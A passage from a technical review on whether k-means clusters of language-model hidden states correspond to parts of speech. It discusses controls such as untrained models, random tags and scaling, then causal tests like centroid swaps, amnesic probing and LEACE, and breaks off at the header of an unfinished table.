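Over half of the variation in every model depends on the specific context. This variation isn't just noise, and some of it may be grammatical, such as whether a verb follows "to" or "will". But the noun-verb distinction shared by all 78 words accounts for only about 1.5–3%.

The combination part is larger than the class part in all six models. When a word such as "walk" changes from noun to verb, its average vector moves. The class part, which moves every word the same way, accounts for only a quarter to two-fifths of the squared movement, and the rest differs from word to word. Meaning could be one reason, since "a park" and "to park" differ in much more than grammar. The experiment on subjects and objects fits this explanation, because a noun usually means the same thing in both roles and the combination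 part there was only 5–9% of the structure in the averages.

These figures probably understate how much word class affects clusters in ordinary text. A word like "kettle" is always a noun, so whatever its vector shares with other nouns would count as an effect of the word rather than of its class. k-means could still use those similarities to group nouns together. The figures for the 78 words are therefore compatible with purity scores above 70%, and suggest that such scores depend mostly on what a word is usually like and much less on its use in a given sentence.

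### Why a probe succeeds where distances fail

A probe can still separate the noun and verb uses of these words. Houghton and colleagues first removed the direction that separates nouns from verbs on average across all the words. They then trained a separate classifier for each word on some of its tokens and tested it on others, with equal numbers of nouns and verbs, so that the word's identity couldn't help. Accuracy at the deepest layer, averaged over words, was 94% for Pythia 1.4B and 90% for OPT-BabyLM 1.3B. It fell to 50–51% when they shuffled the labels within each word.

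In the invented example, the shared class direction is the second coordinate. Without it, "walk" is 10 as a noun and 8 as a verb, while "play" is 0 as a noun and 2 as a verb. A separate classifier for each word would be perfect, but the two would use opposite rules, because the noun has the higher value for "walk" and the lower value for "play". So high accuracy within each word doesn't imply that the noun uses of different words are close together.

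The probe may also get some help from neighbouring words. A hidden state for "walk" can contain traces of a preceding "to", which nearly identifies it as a verb, and removing the shared class direction may not remove all those traces. Houghton and colleagues separately used the previous token's hidden state to predict the combination part. The prediction explained only 11–21% of the combination part for nouns and verbs, so most of it isn't simply carried over from the previous token. But this check used averages, while the probe worked on individual tokens.

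A probe can do so well mainly because it needs only one useful direction. In Pythia 1.4B, a hidden state has 2,048 numbers. If the variation between tokens were spread evenly over 2,048 directions, the average noun and verb would be about 14 standard deviations apart along the class direction, even though class accounts for only 2.4% of the total variation. Real hidden states vary much more in some directions than in others, so the actual gap could be far smaller. A probe can still use a small share of the total variation if little else varies in the same direction.

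k-means adds up the differences in all directions. Assuming that each word occurs equally often and is a noun half the time, the shares in the table give the average squared distance between two tokens. The next table measures it in units of the total variance, so two tokens drawn at random are about 2 apart.

| Pair of tokens | Pythia 1.4B | OPT-BabyLM 125M |
|---|---|---|
| Same word, same class | 1.44 | 1.13 |
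| Same word, different class | 1.81 | 1.42 |
| Different words, same class | 1.96 | 1.95 |
| Different words, different class | 2.05 | 2.07 |

On average, "walk" as a noun is closer to "walk" as a verb than to another noun. The same is true for the other four models. This supports the third reading, that clusters are mainly groups of particular words, but the outcome also depends on the number of clusters.

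Two clusters are too few to give each word its own, and a division into nouns and verbs may be the best available. Suppose all 78 words were equally far apart and k-means ignored the specific context. In Pythia 1.4B, dividing the words into ten groups would then reduce $J$ by 2.2%, while dividing them into five groups and splitting each into noun and verb uses would reduce it by 3.7%. With 44 clusters, grouping by word alone would do better, reducing $J$ by 10.5%, compared with 9.4% for 22 groups split by use. The two methods would do equally well at around 30 clusters.

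That number doesn't apply to real text, where words with similar meanings lie closer together and context accounts for most of the variation. But the calculation shows how a few large clusters could follow use while many small clusters of the same hidden states follow words.

Measuring distance differently would also change the result. Houghton and colleagues repeated the decomposition on the models' scores for possible next tokens. The class part made up 12–15% of the structure in the averages, compared with 5–10% for the hidden states. This somewhat supports the second reading, that the classes are present but need further processing to show clearly.

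### Whether long contexts help

The word before "walk" often shows whether it is a noun or a verb, as in "the walk" and "to walk". Other distinctions can depend on words further away. To test how much the longer context helps, Zhou and colleagues (2022) compared two versions of their masked part-of-speech model, which reconstructs words from the tags around them. One version could use the tags of the whole sentence, and the other could use only two tags on each side.

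| Language | Purity, whole sentence | Purity, two tags on each side |
|---|---|---|
| English, 45 tags | 78.6% | 77.3% |
| German | 71.8% | 68.5% |
| Indonesian | 69.4% | 70.0% |
| Korean | 55.2% | 56.6% |

These are averages of three to five runs, with standard deviations mostly between one and three points, so only the German difference is large enough to take very seriously. Zhou and colleagues note that neighbouring tags are less predictive of each other in Indonesian and Korean than in English and German. A model designed to find strong dependencies between tags would then have less to gain from a longer context.

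They also tried an artificial language with two kinds of noun, each always followed by its own kind of verb. When noun and verb were adjacent, the whole-sentence version found all the classes in 75% of runs, while a version that saw only one tag on each side did so in 95%. With two to four words in between, the whole-sentence version succeeded in 30% of runs, and the short-context versions never did. So a long context was necessary when the informative word was far away, but it often wasn't enough.

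None of these experiments tests whether clusters follow a word's use in the sentence, because the model chooses a cluster from the word alone. Context affects which cluster "walk" gets during training, but every "walk" then goes in the same one. This is probably why the Penn tag for present-tense verbs in phrases like "they walk" wasn't the most common tag in any English cluster, despite having 15,377 tokens. Most of these verbs look the same in phrases like "to walk", where they have a different tag, so a model that puts each word in one cluster can't separate the two uses.

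Multilingual BERT's vectors could in principle have fixed this, since a word's vector changes from sentence to sentence. Adding them made no substantial difference on the 45-tag English text, and with 12 tags English purity fell from 72.3% to 72.1%. But a fix could raise purity only slightly, because so few tokens have a tag other than their word's usual one.

### The missing test

None of the studies described so far runs the most direct test, which is to cluster only ambiguous words and score the result within each word. Houghton and colleagues' 78 forms would be a good starting point. A researcher would collect equal numbers of noun and verb tokens for each form, run k-means on all the tokens together, and label each cluster with its most common tag. Each word's score would be the share of its tokens in clusters whose labels match their tags, and the final score would be the average over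 words. Any method that puts all of a word's tokens in one cluster would get exactly 50%, however well it groups different words.

The test must include equal numbers of examples of each use of a word. *A Novel Challenge Set for Hebrew Morphological Disambiguation and Diacritics Restoration* (2020) covers 21 Hebrew spellings with two analyses each, and for some of them one analysis is 30 or even 129 times as common as the other. At 129 to 1, always choosing the common analysis is over 99% correct. The researchers first sampled 5,000 sentences per word, but this was far from adequate for the unbalanced cases, so they had student annotators check more candidates. An English version would probably need the same extra work for words that are only occasionally verbs.

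Clustering the words together also matters. Running k-means on "walk" alone would show whether the noun-verb split is the largest division among its uses, but not whether its noun uses resemble those of "play". A useful variation would compute the centroids from ordinary text first and then assign the ambiguous tokens to them, which would test the kind of clusters researchers publish.

Two controls would help to interpret a score above 50%. The first is to run the test at layer 0, where the score should be almost exactly 50%, apart from differences such as capital letters. The second is to cluster the hidden states of the *preceding* tokens instead. If that worked just as well, the clusters might only be separating "the" from "to". Repeating the test with only the previous one or two words as context would also show how much the clusters depend on earlier words.

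The closest existing results concern word senses. *In the LLM era, Word Sense Induction remains unsolved* evaluates methods that group the uses of a word by meaning, on text with a natural mix of single-sense and multi-sense words. None of the unsupervised methods beat the rule of putting all uses of a word in one group. This counts against the idea that clusters follow use, but senses are often much harder to tell apart than nouns and verbs, and the rule is always right for words with a single sense. In a balanced noun–verb test, the same rule would score 50%. The first reading predicts that plain k-means will score well above 50%, the second predicts such a score only after some transformation of the hidden states, and the third predicts that plain k-means will stay close to 50%.

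## How much of the grouping does the procedure produce?

k-means returns k clusters from any set with at least k distinct vectors, whether or not there are gaps between them. It also responds to differences due to a word's frequency, its position or the way the tokenizer splits it. Some of the match between clusters and tags may therefore come from the procedure, and each possible source needs its own control.

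### Clusters in a continuous cloud

Suppose 100 tokens lie at equal intervals along a line, with nouns at one end and verbs at the other. With k = 2, k-means cuts the line in the middle, which lowers $J$ to 25% of its value for a single cluster. With k = 5, it makes five blocks of 20, and $J$ falls to 4% of the single-cluster value. Token 20 is then grouped with token 1, 19 places away, but not with its neighbour, token 21.

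The silhouette score averages about 0.62 for the two halves and 0.54 for the five blocks, even though there are no gaps between the groups. Scores this high therefore don't show that clusters are separate.

If the first 50 tokens are nouns and the rest are verbs, the two halves also have a purity of 100%. This shows that nouns lie near other nouns, but not that the model separates nouns and verbs into two distinct groups, because there could be a gradual transition between them.

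With hundreds of coordinates, the silhouette can also mislead in the opposite direction, by being close to zero for well-separated clusters. For example, suppose two round clouds of tokens in 768 dimensions have a standard deviation of 1 in every coordinate and centres ten units apart. Fewer than one token in a million would be closer to the wrong centre. But two tokens are typically about 39.2 apart within a cloud and 40.4 apart between clouds, so the silhouette is only about 0.03.

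Ollu and Komodakis (2026) found silhouettes in this range, between 0.003 and 0.075, when they ran k-means on real input embeddings, the fixed vectors that represent tokens before a model adds any context. In *Denoising Hierarchical Representations*, they warn against treating these values as evidence of well-separated clusters. With 16 clusters, the groups were still easy to recognise. In one vocabulary, they included punctuation, word endings, function words and concrete nouns. So groups can be meaningful even when silhouettes are low and no clear gaps separate them.

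Ollu and Komodakis wanted the clusters as an extra signal for a text generator, so they also trained it with randomly assigned clusters. Only the k-means clusters improved the generated text. This rules out the possibility that any 16 groups would have helped, but k-means may still have cut up a continuous cloud. The blocks on the line would probably beat random groups too, because neighbouring tokens are alike.

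A better control for continuity is to draw vectors from a single normal distribution with the same mean and covariance as the hidden states, then cluster those. If $J$ falls just as fast and the silhouette is just as high, the real clustering provides no evidence of separate groups. To test two particular clusters, a researcher can compute their centroids on half the text, project tokens from the other half onto the line between them, and look for a dip in density near the middle. The test needs the other half because k-means may have placed the boundary where the first half happened to have few tokens.

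### Choosing the number of clusters

Sajjad and colleagues chose k = 1,000 by judgement after trying two standard methods. One was the elbow method, which plots $J$ against k and is used to find a bend after which extra clusters reduce $J$ much less. Their curve kept falling without a bend, and large values of k produced many clusters with fewer than five words. We would expect such a curve from a continuous cloud (on the line, $J$ falls smoothly as $1/k^2$), but also from words that form groups within groups at many scales.

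The silhouette method picks the k with the highest score. In their case it picked 10, which they considered far too coarse. Nested groups can also explain such a result. Suppose eight tokens lie on a line at 0, 1, 4, 5, 20, 21, 24 and 25. The first four belong to one word class and the last four to another, and each close pair is two tokens of the same word. The silhouette score is 0.85 for the two classes and 0.75 for the four words, because splitting a class puts another cluster very close to each word, which lowers the score. The method therefore picks the two classes, although the four words are equally real groups.

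The score has a related bias when there are three or more clusters, because it compares each item only with the nearest other group, as Marques, Heitmann and colleagues (2026) point out in *Technical Manual for a Toolkit for Measuring Contextual Individuation*. Two groups that lie close together lower each other's scores, while an isolated third group looks unusually well separated. If "the" and "my" had neighbouring clusters and punctuation lay far away, punctuation would seem the best-defined class mainly because of where the other two were. Marques and colleagues avoid this by computing the score for one pair of groups at a time.

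Sajjad and colleagues tried between 200 and 1,600 clusters and repeated their 1,000-cluster analysis with 600. The trends across layers stayed much the same, so they don't depend on the choice of 1,000. Repeating the analysis with different numbers of clusters is probably the most practical approach, since there may be no single correct number. A finding that appears with 45 clusters but not with 30 or 60 deserves much less confidence.

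### The common offset and extreme coordinates

*How Contextual are Contextualized Word Representations?* (Ethayarajh, 2019) found that hidden states occupy a narrow cone, rather than spreading evenly around zero, in almost every layer of BERT, GPT-2 and ELMo, an older recurrent model. In the last layer of GPT-2, two randomly chosen words had an average cosine similarity of almost 1. Much of this similarity comes from an offset that all the vectors share.

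The offset is most harmful to methods that use a fixed threshold. If a method groups all pairs with a cosine above 0.9, and nearly every pair qualifies, everything ends up in one group. k-means assigns each state to the nearest centroid, so the offset matters less, and it has no effect if the states aren't normalised.

A few coordinates with extreme values are a more serious problem for k-means. *All Bark and No Bite* (Timkey and van Schijndel, 2021) calls them rogue dimensions and finds that they dominate measures of similarity between hidden states. In an invented example, hidden states have 767 coordinates with a standard deviation of 1 and one with a standard deviation of 100. A noun token differs from the noun centroid by 0.1 in each ordinary coordinate and from the verb centroid by 1. In the extreme coordinate, it is 40 from the noun centroid and 10 from the verb centroid. K-means therefore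 assigns it to the verb cluster, because its squared distance is about 1,608 to the noun centroid and 867 to the verb centroid.

| Squared distance | To the noun centroid | To the verb centroid |
|---|---|---|
| 767 ordinary coordinates | 7.67 | 767 |
| Extreme coordinate | 1,600 | 100 |
| Total | 1,607.67 | 867 |
| Total after standardising | 7.83 | 767.01 |

k-means puts the token with the verbs, although it is closer to the nouns in 767 of the 768 coordinates. Centring alone doesn't help, since the distances stay the same. Centring followed by scaling to length one doesn't help much either. The extreme coordinate has 93% of the total variance, so most of the scaled vectors would point almost straight along it in one direction or the other, and two clusters would simply separate the positive values from the negative ones.

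Standardising also divides each coordinate by its standard deviation, which puts the token back with the nouns. But this enlarges coordinates that barely vary, which may contain mostly noise. It also doesn't remove the influence of a dominant direction spread over many coordinates. Because every choice of scaling can affect the clusters, the sensible control is to cluster raw, centred and standardised vectors and report how much the clusters change.

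Timkey and van Schijndel found that the rogue dimensions respond especially to full stops and to the first position in the input. In layers 2 to 11 of GPT-2 and RoBERTa, pairs of first-position tokens had a mean cosine similarity above 0.99, compared with 0.623 and 0.564 for tokens elsewhere. A few such tokens can greatly affect k-means. If passages are 512 tokens long and the first token lies about 23 times as far from the overall mean as the others, first tokens account for half of $J$ before clustering. k-means would then put them in their own cluster, regardless of part of speech. The Qwen2.5 study avoided this by leaving out the first token of each document.

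### Frequency, position, capitals and word pieces

Of the rival explanations, word frequency is the hardest to tell apart from grammar, because most very frequent words are function words and most rare words are nouns, verbs, adjectives or adverbs. A split between frequent and rare words could easily be mistaken for one between function and content words. *Low Anisotropy Sense Retrofitting (LASeR)* (2021) found that frequent and rare words differ clearly along the two directions of greatest variation in the hidden states of BERT and XLNet, though it could not establish this for GPT-2 or ELECTRA.

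In an extreme case, the largest cluster Ollu and Komodakis found on one vocabulary consisted of placeholder entries that BERT's tokenizer reserves. These entries have no grammar or meaning in common, but they all have a frequency of zero in the text.

Words whose frequency is unusual for their class are a good test of whether frequency explains a cluster. If a cluster contains "of", "in" and the less common "beneath", but not the very common noun "time", frequency alone can't explain it. Limiting each word type to ten tokens, as Sajjad and colleagues did, doesn't rule out frequency as the explanation, because it leaves any frequency information in the vectors.

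Tokens after the first can also cluster by position in a way that resembles a word class. Full stops come at the ends of sentences, and pronouns and determiners often come at the start. If the rogue dimensions separate full stops from other tokens, a cluster of only full stops isn't evidence of a punctuation class, which would also include commas and semicolons. Comparing only tokens from the middle of sentences would remove much of the effect of position.

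Capitals help identify proper nouns, but one version of BERT converts all text to lower case. Sajjad and colleagues found that 16% of that version's clusters matched a Penn tag, compared with 13% for the version with capitals. With coarse tags, the figures were 43% and 42%. The matches therefore don't generally depend on capitals, although clusters of names in the version with capitals may.

Word endings are harder to separate from grammar. One of the clusters Sajjad and colleagues show contains words that begin verb phrases and end in "-ed". The cluster could reflect their shared tense or their shared last letters. It follows tense if irregular verbs such as "went" and "took" join "walked", and spelling if words such as "naked" and "hundred" join instead.

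The tokenizer can also divide a part of speech. In Ollu and Komodakis's clusters, word pieces that continue an earlier piece formed their own group. So if a researcher represents each rare word by its last piece, rare nouns may be separated from common nouns that the tokenizer keeps whole. Analyzing only unsplit words avoids this problem but excludes most rare words. Some tokenizers also encode the same word differently at the start of a text than after a space, so Marques and colleagues locate words by character position in the original text instead of by matching strings.

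The reference tags and the clusters can share errors. Sajjad and colleagues tagged their text automatically with a classifier based on BERT, then compared the tags with clusters from BERT and similar models. If BERT misrepresents a word, the tag and the cluster may both be wrong in the same way and count as a match. The tagger was 96.7% accurate on its test data, so shared errors can't explain most of the matches, but hand-tagged text would avoid the problem.

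### Different runs, different clusters

If tokens are spread evenly around a circle, every straight cut through the centre gives the same $J$ for k = 2. Two runs of k-means will usually cut in different places, and even when their clusters are matched as well as possible, the runs agree on only about 75% of tokens on average. Either run alone would return two compact clusters, but repeating k-means from different starts and comparing which tokens end up together would reveal the disagreement.

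However, a stable result doesn't prove that the groups are separate. On the line of 100 tokens, k-means with two clusters finds the same halves every time because there is only one best way to split the line.

Rumbelow measured the stability of exemplar partitioning, the one-pass algorithm that produced her AxBench regions. The hidden state that starts a region is its exemplar, and each later state joins the region of the nearest exemplar within a distance threshold.

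Rumbelow keeps the exemplars fixed because, when the regions were centred on moving means, some often drifted towards the overall mean and absorbed most of the data. The geometry of high-dimensional space probably explains this. If vectors lie at distance 1 from the overall mean in unrelated directions, any two of them are about 1.41 apart. A new vector is therefore closer to the centre of a region at the overall mean than to almost any exemplar. Standard k-means is less vulnerable because it revisits all the vectors and can reassign the early ones.

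Fixed exemplars make the result depend on the order of the text, since whichever vector arrives first becomes the exemplar. Rumbelow shuffled the order five times for layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, at three thresholds that gave about 300 to 4,900 regions. She then paired regions from different runs by the similarity of their means. A simple formula predicted fairly well which regions would reappear (rank correlation about 0.68):

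$$D = \log_{10}(n\,c^2)$$

Here $n$ is the number of members, and $c$ is their coherence, which is 1 if they all point the same way and falls as they spread out. Regions in the highest fifth by $D$ had a mean cosine of 0.80–0.83 with their partners in other runs, compared with 0.59–0.62 for the lowest fifth. Even the higher range corresponds to an angle of about 35 degrees, and because regions are paired by how well they match, unrelated regions would also score above zero. These figures don't apply to k-means, which doesn't depend on text order in this way.

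Rumbelow gives a grammatical region that absorbs many kinds of token as an example of a large region whose mean is poorly determined. By the formula, a broad noun region with 10,000 members and a coherence of 0.2 has a $D$ of 2.6, while a region for a single word with 1,000 members and a coherence of 0.9 has a $D$ of 2.9. Discarding unstable regions, as Rumbelow suggests, may therefore leave more groups of particular words and fewer word classes.

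### Clusters in untrained models

An untrained network can still produce clusters that look grammatical. Suppose a sample again has 100 tokens. The 40 nouns and 30 verbs are all different words, the 15 determiners are ten tokens of "the" and five of "a", and the 15 punctuation marks are nine commas and six full stops. Each word type has a random vector at right angles to all the others. With k = 5, $J$ is lowest when "the", "a", the comma and the full stop each have their own cluster and everything else is in the fifth.

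Purity is then 70%, compared with 40% for labeling every token a noun. All the determiners and punctuation marks are in pure clusters, although the vectors encode only which tokens are the same word. A real untrained transformer starts out similarly, because each word type has its own random input vector.

Attention also draws tokens' vectors together, because it replaces each vector with a mixture that includes other tokens' vectors. For example, if two tokens have values of 0 and 10, and each new value is three quarters the token's own and one quarter the other's, they move to 2.5 and 7.5. With random weights, this mixing can also give similar vectors to words with similar neighbours, which was Tony Plate's objection to Elman's averages.

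*Part 1: Do Metastable Token Clusters Exist in Trained Transformers?* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, measured the share of token pairs with a cosine similarity above 0.9. In GPT-2 Large with random weights, the share levelled off at about 0.75. In trained GPT-2 models, it depended on size: it was between 0.01 and 0.16 in the large and extra-large versions but reached 0.87–0.97 in the small one. An untrained ALBERT, a variant of BERT that applies one layer repeatedly, reached 1.0 by about the third layer. The post concludes that the architecture causes tokens to cluster and that training slows their collapse into a single point.

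But these untrained "clusters" are not much like parts of speech. If two tokens with a cosine above 0.9 belong to the same group, a 75% share of such pairs requires a single group with about 87% of the tokens. Five equal groups would give a share of only 20%. The measure may also reflect an offset shared by all the hidden states, which raises the cosine of every pair. So the post is good evidence that closeness alone proves little about learning, but not that untrained models separate nouns from verbs.

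*Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar problem for sparse autoencoders. The Gemini test of the Qwen2.5 clusters needs the same comparison with an untrained model, since such a model can also produce the single-word clusters that pass the test.

If a trained model and an untrained one get the same purity with the same text, tokenizer and k, the trained model's score isn't evidence that it learned word classes. If the trained model scores much higher, training caused the difference, but the model may have learned frequency, spelling or topic rather than word classes. The comparison also doesn't show whether the clusters group tokens by word or by how the word is used.

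A low score for the untrained model can also be misleading. Its vectors may lie so close together that a small offset or a few extreme coordinates decide the clusters, so both models need to be tested with the same set of scalings. Another useful control keeps the trained input vectors and randomises only the layers above them. If this version scores as well as the full model, the trained layers add nothing to the match.

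Comparing one model before and after it learns something is a cleaner test. In *Latent Taxonomies*, Sobotka, Goliakova and colleagues (2026) invented eight entities with nonsense names and organised them in a tree, so that entities on the same branch shared properties. They then continued training existing models on data that included sentences about these properties. Afterwards, clustering recovered the tree perfectly from the hidden states of OLMo 2 1B and almost perfectly from those of Pythia 160M. The same procedure failed before this training, so the algorithm, the tokenizer and the general geometry of the layer can't explain the result.

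Even with only eight entities, a perfect match is unlikely to be luck, because there are 315 balanced trees of this shape. For parts of speech, a researcher could measure purity and recall at the checkpoints saved during Pythia's training, starting with the random weights at step 0. This would show when each class appears and how much of the final score was there before training.

### Random tags as a control

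*Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) introduces another control for probes, the control task, which gives each word type a random tag and uses that tag for all its tokens. "Walk," for example, might be tagged as a preposition everywhere it appears. Since the tags have nothing to do with grammar, a probe can only learn them word by word. A probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real tags minus its accuracy on the random ones. On part-of-speech tagging, Hewitt and Liang found that linear probes were more selective than small neural networks of similar accuracy.

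*Probing via Prompting* (2022) objects that low selectivity may not be caused by the probe. Its own probe, which works by prompting the model, scored 74.48% on random tags, only 19.80 points below its score on real ones, even though other tests had suggested that this probe learned little by itself. The paper argues that hidden states may already contain the information a control task requires. This seems right, since they contain a lot of information about which word each token is. Low selectivity is therefore better evidence that word identity is enough for the task than that the probe is too powerful.

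In the example with random vectors, the clusters stay fixed while each word type gets a random tag, drawn in the original proportions. These tags are then used to name and score the clusters. The four clusters that contain a single word remain pure, and about 28 of the other 70 tokens share the most common tag, so purity is about 58%. The real tags gave 70%, so the selectivity, which is the difference between the two, is 12 points.

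The vectors were random, so even those 12 points don't reflect learned grammar. They arise because all the rare words in the example are nouns or verbs. If words swap tags only with others of similar frequency, purity on the random tags is 70% and selectivity falls to zero. A control that ignores frequency would therefore make an untrained model appear to encode some information about word classes.

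The same idea works for position. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) shuffles the real labels among hidden states at the same position, so a probe can't beat the control by using position alone. All 50 probes in its main analysis beat this control. For clusters, a researcher could shuffle tags among tokens at the same position in their sentences and measure how far purity falls.

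### A checklist of controls

The two most useful controls are probably clustering an untrained copy of the model and scoring against frequency-matched random tags, because both take little compute and would detect clusters that only group particular words. A thorough study would include most of the controls below.

| Possible source of the grouping | Control | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| A continuous cloud | Cluster artificial vectors with the same mean and covariance | $J$ and silhouette are about the same |
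| The choice of k | Repeat with half and twice as many clusters | The finding appears at only one k |
| Offset or extreme coordinates | Drop first tokens; compare raw, centred and standardised vectors | Members change with the scaling |
| A size constraint, as in Focus | Vary the target sizes | Classes split or merge to fit |
| Frequency | Check common nouns and rare prepositions | They group by frequency |
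| Position | Use tokens from the middle of sentences | The cluster disappears |
| Spelling and word pieces | Check irregular forms; use unsplit words | "Went" is far from "walked" |
| Random start | Compare token membership over at least ten runs | Runs with similar $J$ disagree |
| Architecture and word identity | Cluster an untrained copy and training checkpoints | The untrained copy scores nearly as well |
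| Naming clusters after frequent words | Score against random tags swapped between words of similar frequency | Selectivity is close to zero |

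## Does the model use the categories?

A cluster that passes all these controls may still play no part in the model's predictions. Suppose hidden states have two coordinates, with nouns near (1, 5) and verbs near (−1, −5), and the model's later computations depend only on the first coordinate. k-means would separate the nouns from the verbs mostly by the second coordinate, which accounts for 100 of the 104 units of squared distance between them. Setting that coordinate to zero would not change any of the model's predictions.

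Purity and probes measure whether information is present in hidden states. To find out whether the model uses it, a researcher has to change the hidden states and watch the predictions. *Inference Time Causal Probing in LLMs* (2026) calls this causal probing and gives the example of a subject's number. If a researcher changes only "singular" to "plural" in a hidden state, a model that uses this information should switch from "is" to "are". The equivalent test for word classes would change only a token's class and check whether the model continues as it does after tokens of the new class.

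Hidden states can contain information that has little effect on the model's output. *From Simulation to Enaction* (2026) found centroids in Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct that represent how uncertain the model is about its output. Pushing hidden states towards centroids spanning 0.93 nats of uncertainty changed the actual uncertainty by only 0.04 to 0.06 nats. Pushing them towards centroids for surprise, a related quantity, changed the actual uncertainty by roughly the expected amount.

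### Replacing a hidden state with a centroid

The author of the Qwen2.5 study tried an intervention with two of the k-means clusters. The model reads a prompt, and the hidden state of the last token after layer 20 is swapped for one that points in the direction of a chosen centroid:

$$h' = m + \lVert h - m \rVert \, \frac{c}{\lVert c \rVert}$$

Here $m$ is the mean of all hidden states and $c$ is the centroid, computed from centred vectors. The new state is as far from the mean as the old one. For example, if $m$ is (10, 0), $h$ is (13, 4) and $c$ points straight up, the new state is (10, 5). The swap happens only once, but later tokens can attend to the altered state in the layers above 20, so it continues to affect the text.

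In one example, the prompt stopped mid-sentence, after "was", and the centroid came from a cluster of sentence-final full stops. The model would have finished the sentence, but after the swap it produced a capital letter, as if starting a new one. In the other, the prompt ended in "import java", and the centroid came from a cluster that mostly contains the token "org" in Java code. The model continued with the name of an "org" package instead of a "java" one.

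So the later layers can evidently use these centroids. But the author shows only two examples, with no success rate and no matched control, such as a swap of the same size in a random direction. Both centroids also come from the finest level of the tree, which has 2,048 clusters, and each represents essentially one word or mark. The author doesn't show results for the large "nouns" or "verbs" clusters, which would test word classes much better.

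Even a high success rate wouldn't show that the model uses the category, because replacing the whole hidden state changes the word as well as its class. *Copying Before Suppression* (2026) makes the general point that this kind of replacement doesn't identify which feature of the state matters. Word identity matters by itself. In *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?*, Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026) deleted sparse autoencoder features that respond to a single token, which lowered the model's score for that token in 178 of 208 layer conditions. A model that starts a new sentence when its hidden state is replaced with the full stop centroid may therefore be responding to the full stop itself rather than to its category.

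Rumbelow warns that a cluster's mean may be a vector the model never produces, which is another problem for broad clusters. The centroid of 5,000 full stops is probably close to a real full stop, but the centroid of all nouns may not resemble any noun. If the model produced nonsense when given that centroid, it would be hard to tell whether it doesn't use the noun class or the input was unlike anything in its training.

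Rana (2026), in *The Shape of Wisdom*, shows what a better-controlled test looks like, using factual answers instead of word classes. For each answer, such as "Argentina", Rana averaged the hidden states of questions to which the model gave that answer. To correct a wrong answer, he added the difference between two centroids to the hidden state:

$$h' = h + (c_{\text{right}} - c_{\text{given}})$$

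Moving the state this way keeps whatever else it contains. Near the end of Qwen2.5-7B, the move corrected 94% of wrong answers. Across four models, random moves of the same length changed the reply in 14–34% of cases but gave the right answer in only 2–4%. A changed continuation is therefore weak evidence unless it is the predicted one and happens much more often than with random moves. The two Qwen2.5 examples show only that the continuation changed.

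Rana also found information that was present but had no such effect. One layer before the answers became easy to read, the nearest centroid already identified 28% of Qwen's answers, compared with 6–8% for shuffled answers. Yet moves in the earlier layers corrected at most 1% of errors. Rana acknowledges that late moves may work partly by writing the answer almost directly into the output. A test of word classes should therefore cover several layers.

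### Deleting part-of-speech information from BERT

Removing information avoids the need to choose a replacement. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, trained a linear classifier to predict tags from BERT's final hidden states, deleted the directions it used, and trained another classifier on what was left. They repeated this until a new classifier did barely better than always guessing the most common tag. Deleting a direction $w$ means subtracting the part of the hidden state that lies along it:

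$$h' = h - \frac{h \cdot w}{\lVert w \rVert^2}\, w$$

They then passed the altered states to BERT's output layer and measured how often it predicted the right word. As a control, they deleted the same number of random directions.

Deleting information about 12 coarse part-of-speech tags lowered word-prediction accuracy from 94.1% to 61.9%, compared with 89.7% for the control. Not everything a probe could read affected word prediction. Probes identified the starts of phrases with 85% accuracy, against 59% for guessing, but deleting this information left word-prediction accuracy at 94%.

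However, a hidden state in this version of BERT has 768 numbers, and removing the 45 fine-grained tags meant deleting 585 directions. Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025) repeated the experiment in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* and had to delete 765 directions for those tags, which leaves almost nothing of the hidden state. Deleting random directions then did more damage than deleting the tags, so this version of the test provides no evidence that BERT uses fine-grained tags.

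They also tried LEACE (least-squares concept erasure), a more precise method. Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023) proved in *LEACE* that no linear classifier can do better than a constant guess if and only if every class has the same mean vector. LEACE makes the class means equal while changing the hidden states as little as possible, so it removes no more directions than there are tags.

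| Method | Tags | Directions deleted | Accuracy without tag information | Accuracy with random deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated classifiers, 2020 | 12 | 264 | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Repeated classifiers, 2020 | 45 | 585 | 12.3% | 56.5% |
| Repeated classifiers, 2025 | 12 | 240 | 73.0% | 90.2% |
| Repeated classifiers, 2025 | 45 | 765 | 14.6% | 4.9% |
| LEACE, 2025 | 12 | 12 | 90.2% | 94.0% |
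| LEACE, 2025 | 45 | 45 | 71.0% | 94.0% |

The effect of removing coarse tags shrinks from 32 points in the original study to four with LEACE. For fine tags, the effect with LEACE is still 23 points. Some of that may come from removing information about individual words, since several fine tags, such as those for "to" and the comma, apply to only one or two word types.

Also, the input in these experiments included the word BERT had to predict, so the task was mostly copying. Hiding the word tests prediction better, and BERT's accuracy is then 57.0% before anything is removed. LEACE lowers it to 50.4% with coarse tags and 37.6% with fine ones, while random deletion leaves it close to 57% in both cases. These figures come from a single run, but the differences are large enough that BERT very probably uses part-of-speech information.

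Deleting part-of-speech information mainly hurts predictions of closed-class words. When Elazar and colleagues deleted coarse tags from BERT's representations of masked words, accuracy fell from 82% to 17% on determiners and from 78% to 4% on conjunctions. Accuracy on nouns fell only from 43% to 34%, and random deletion alone lowered it to 39%. BERT often predicted content words in place of function words, such as "rotate" for "and". Knowing that a missing word is a determiner leaves only a few candidates, while knowing that it is a noun leaves thousands, so we would expect this pattern even if BERT represented both classes equally well. Dobrzeniecka and colleagues found a similar pattern with LEACE, but their percentages are consistent with a sample of as few as 34 determiners and five conjunctions.

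### Deleting it from every layer of larger models

Deleting information from one layer may have little effect if later layers can rebuild it. When Elazar and colleagues kept the word visible and removed coarse tags from any of BERT's first seven layers, probes on later layers still came within 6 to 13 points of their usual accuracy. A small effect from deletion in an early layer therefore doesn't show that the information is unused there.

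Belrose and colleagues dealt with this by erasing the tags at every layer, which they call concept scrubbing. They fitted LEACE at the first layer, applied it, fed the altered states to the next layer, and fitted LEACE again there. They used seven decoders, with about four million tokens for fitting and another four million for testing. An automatic tagger supplied Universal Dependencies tags. The scores are in bits per byte of text, and lower is better.

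| Model | Unmodified | Random directions erased | Tags erased | Predicting from token frequency alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
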